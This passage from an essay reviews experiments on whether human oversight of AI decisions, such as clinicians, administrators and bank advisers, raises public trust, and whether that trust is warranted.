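Participants chose one system from each pair, so they chose half the systems they saw. For visas, an effect of 18 points means they picked the most accurate systems about 59% of the time and the least accurate about 41%. Human involvement had a much smaller effect, raising the share from about 48% with no administrator to 52% with the most involvement. The last figure in that row, for parking permits with a lot of discretion, is too small to distinguish from zero. In that task, people liked systems best when administrators made only 25% of the decision. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* connects this to worries about human bias.

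Cost and accuracy mattered more to people than human involvement, but the comparison depends on the range of values the researchers chose. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts the error rate from 20% to 1%. If the choice had been between 98% and 99%, accuracy might have mattered no more than the administrator's involvement. A right of appeal is also a kind of oversight, and people cared about it much more than about the administrator's share of the decision.

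Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm, but found little evidence that it did. This is surprising, because an algorithm's mistakes should matter less if administrators make most of the decision. Participants may have added up the good and bad features without considering how they affect each other, or they may have taken the accuracy figure to describe the whole system.

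### A clinician in the room

Human involvement mattered more to American patients. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI model would diagnose it from a photograph. Participants compared six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, had helped draw up the list of nine roles that a human can play in an automated process.

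| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than a specialist | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI is about as good as a specialist | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI is about as good as a general practitioner | AI is worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 |
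| AI learned from data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the AI | No approval | 11.1 |
| The Mayo Clinic has certified the AI | No certification | 11.1 |
| The local hospital has certified the AI | No certification | 7.8 |

The AI's performance had the largest effect, just as accuracy had mattered more than human involvement in the British study. But the clinician's presence had an effect of 18 points, compared with at most four for administrators in Britain. People may care more about human involvement when the decision concerns their own body rather than a stranger's visa. A clinician in the room can also answer questions and offer reassurance, which are good reasons to prefer a visit even if the diagnosis is no more accurate. These benefits can't fully explain the effect, though, because participants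 also said they would trust the diagnosis itself more.

Participants learned only that a clinician was present, not whether she would examine the rash, how long she would have, or whether she could overrule the AI. The published results are also averages, so they don't show whether people cared less about the clinician when the AI was better than a specialist, as would be expected if they wanted her mainly to catch errors.

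The experiment is one of the few to test certificates. Local certification had the smallest effect, although Bracic and colleagues note that a local review can show whether an AI system works well in the hospital where it will be used. Patients may have judged the certifier's reputation rather than the relevance of its check. That would be fairly reasonable, since most people don't know how competent their local hospital is at testing software, and a famous clinic has more to lose by certifying a bad product.

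Zhu et al. (2026) studied labels that tell patients about a medical AI device. Information about provider oversight, regulatory approval, performance and added value raised the odds of trusting a device and intending to use it by 47% to 73%. If half of patients would have been willing to use the device without this information, that would raise the share to between 60% and 63%. Information about safety management protocols had less influence. Such protocols may do more for safety than a reviewer's name on a label, but patients find it harder to picture what they involve.

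### When a human supervisor lowers credibility

Adding a human does not always raise trust. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,100 people in Hungary using descriptions of decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. Half the descriptions involved a human, and half were of automated decisions. People found the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every field except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities.

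*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), published in *Psychology & Marketing*, reports a clearer exception. Participants saw the same investment report, attributed to a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI or an AI under human supervision. They found it least credible when it was attributed to the supervised AI. The differences were small, and the labels had no effect on how they invested.

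This result is a problem for any organisation that expects the phrase "human in the loop" to gain people's trust. One possible explanation is that the phrase reminds readers that the AI makes mistakes, without giving them a reason to think the supervisor will catch those mistakes. Readers may also have wondered who was responsible for the report.

A second experiment compared five beliefs that might explain how a report's source affects its credibility. The most important by far was the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". This suggests that people value a competent check rather than the human supervisor herself, and that a label helps only if it convinces them that such a check took place.

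This finding could be good news, because people who care about competent checking might respond to evidence of it. But the researchers identified a belief about oversight, which an organisation can encourage without improving its checks. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people may find a report credible because they believe someone competent checked it, or assume someone checked it because they find it credible for other reasons. To separate the two, researchers could tell a random half of readers what the supervisor had done, for instance that she had recalculated every figure, and see whether their view of the report changed.

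### Whether better oversight earns more trust

None of the experiments described so far varied how well a reviewer did her job. Participants did not hear that one reviewer had ten seconds per case and another ten minutes, or that only one of two reviewers could overrule the system. They also did not see a record of the errors a reviewer had corrected. Experiments that do vary this are rare, and the closest one concerns the order of a doctor's steps.

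*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments in which people in Germany imagined being patients at four eye consultations. In the first, 489 participants read about a doctor who used no AI, a doctor whose AI highlighted features in images of the retina, or a doctor whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

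On a seven-point scale, average trust in the decision was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. In their comments, many participants worried that a tired or hurried doctor would simply repeat what the AI had said, and several suggested that the doctor should reach her own view first.

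The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that suggestion. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was about 5.5 if the AI only highlighted features and 4.9 if it suggested a diagnosis. When she assessed the images herself before seeing the AI's output, the figures were about 5.5 and 5.4, a difference that was not significant. Having the doctor assess the images first therefore removed most of the drop in trust caused by using a diagnostic AI.

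This is the best evidence that people pay attention to how a human oversees AI as well as whether one does. It also suggests that the public understands automation bias fairly well. However, respondents were judging a procedure that sounds sensible but has uncertain benefits. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who gave their own view first were no more accurate overall. A hospital that adopted the procedure could gain its patients' trust without making fewer mistakes.

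Real patients would also find the procedure harder to notice. The descriptions stated what the doctor did and when, yet the researchers excluded 108 people from the second experiment who could not correctly say whether she had assessed the images first. Including them did not change the pattern of results. The participants were mostly women in their twenties, many of them part-time students with jobs, and older patients with serious eye disease might respond differently.

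In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied the opposite case, in which people learn that control over AI is weak. They gave about 1,200 people in the UK descriptions of how officials or AI systems might handle taxes, welfare claims and risk assessments for bail. Some descriptions mentioned only the benefits of AI. Others added that people could not easily understand its decisions, that they could not fully challenge them, or that the government would come to depend on it and lose its own expertise.

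When people read only about the benefits, their average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. But their sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading about any one of the three problems as well raised it to about 5.4 and brought trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 70% of those who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI.

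People disliked the idea of AI that nobody could challenge. Yet all three problems had similar effects, so participants may have been reacting to bad news in general. In a pilot study, though, each description changed the specific belief it targeted. For example, people who read that AI decisions were hard to contest became less confident that they could challenge unfair treatment by the state. But the experiment had no version in which officials could easily reverse the AI's decisions, so it can't show whether good oversight would have restored trust.

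### What people say and what they do

Nearly all these participants answered questions about imaginary situations. None had to take a drug or accept a refused visa, and saying you trust a system is different from relying on it. In Schaffernak's first experiment, people trusted the diagnostic AI less but were not significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice.

It is hard to predict whether surveys overestimate or underestimate how much human oversight affects people's behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people who had to act on advice strongly preferred human advice, while people who only judged it considered AI advice equally valid. Surveys may therefore underestimate the effect of a human presence. But the meta-analysis compared human advice with AI advice,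 and a human who supervises an AI might have a different effect.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a study at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained an AI model to predict which borrowers would default. They then asked 27 of the bank's advisers to assess past loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. The advisers had the final say and earned money for correct recommendations.

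The overseers were active, in that their recommendations differed from the AI's about 30% of the time even after they saw its rating. But their recommendations were not significantly more or less accurate than the AI's alone, so their changes did about as much harm as good.

The researchers then approached customers visiting the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer decided on ten loans, received advice and could then change their decisions. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker. Each set of advice was correct on seven of the ten loans.

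Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. But customers who knew about both followed it no more closely than those who heard only about the banker. This suggests that the effect did not come from a belief that a banker and an AI would make better decisions together. In an online experiment, Yang and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and traced the effect mostly to "emotional trust", meaning people felt more comfortable relying on a source that included a person.

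This result seems to contradict the finding in *Psychology & Marketing* that source labels did not affect investment, but the two experiments differed in several ways that might explain the discrepancy. The bank's customers were in their own branch, and they learned that a banker had made the final decision. "Human-supervised AI" is vaguer, and readers of an investment report may not have pictured anyone in particular. A bank could test which difference mattered by giving customers the same advice under both descriptions.

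### Whether visible oversight breeds unwarranted trust

The In-Mind article warns that a doctor's presence can raise trust without improving anything. It compares this to the picture of a credit card shown during a smartphone payment, which makes the payment feel familiar. The warning also applies to regulation. One of the AI Act's stated aims is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and visible oversight might increase uptake without making the AI more trustworthy.

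Part of this charge has good support. People often prefer AI with a human involved, as the American patients did, and experiments show that reviewers miss many errors and introduce new ones. But these results come from different people looking at different systems. The clinician in the rash experiment was hypothetical, so nobody could measure how many wrong diagnoses she would have caught. Participants may have imagined a careful doctor with time to look at the rash, and such a doctor might have deserved their trust. The claim that they would have trusted a careless doctor just as much is an inference.

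The bank experiment comes closest to showing unwarranted trust, because the researchers knew how accurate the advice was. A banker's involvement made customers rely more on the advice without making it more accurate. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, the extra reliance was unwarranted, since the quality of the advice did not cause it.

Yang and colleagues found that the customers nevertheless ended up better off, because the advice was good enough to be worth following. People can therefore gain from trust that rests on poor grounds, but the same trust would have cost these customers money if the advice had been bad. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) similarly argues that the use or acceptance of an AI system does not show by itself that people are right to rely on it, and that researchers have to compare their reliance with evidence of how trustworthy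 the system is.

The evidence also suggests that the public is less gullible than the charge implies. Participants in Britain and the United States gave the AI's performance more weight than a human's presence when they knew about both. Outside an experiment, a patient can see the doctor but usually doesn't know the AI's error rate. If she then relies on the doctor's presence, the hospital is at least partly to blame for not giving her better information. The *Psychology & Marketing* result suggests that simply announcing a supervisor may not impress people at all.

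A direct test would need reviewers of known quality, including some who make results worse. The mammogram experiment offers a template, because its inexperienced radiologists raised the error rate from 30% to 38%. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors and overrode only 2% of the correct ratings would have cut the rate from 30% to about 7%.

Researchers could set up a task with reviewers like these and pay participants for correct final decisions. Some participants would receive the AI's advice with no mention of a reviewer. Others would receive the advice after either the poor reviewer or the good one had checked it, and would be told only that an expert had done so. If people followed the advice checked by the poor reviewer more often than the AI's advice alone, and earned less as a result, the experiment would show that visible oversight can create harmful, unwarranted trust.

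These participants could not be expected to tell the two reviewers apart, because they would have heard the same thing about both. The researchers would need two more groups who also saw the error rates with and without review. If these groups relied much more on the good reviewer than on the poor one, publishing such figures could make the public's trust better founded. If they relied on both equally, they would be giving more weight to a human's presence than to clear evidence against it, and the charge would be much more serious.

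The choice of figures to show participants would matter. In 1,000 cases with a 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists would correct about 59 of the AI's errors and change about 142 of its correct ratings to wrong ones. A hospital could truthfully advertise the 59 corrections and leave out the 142 new errors. The researchers could test whether an accurate but incomplete record misleads people more than no record by showing some participants only the number of corrections.
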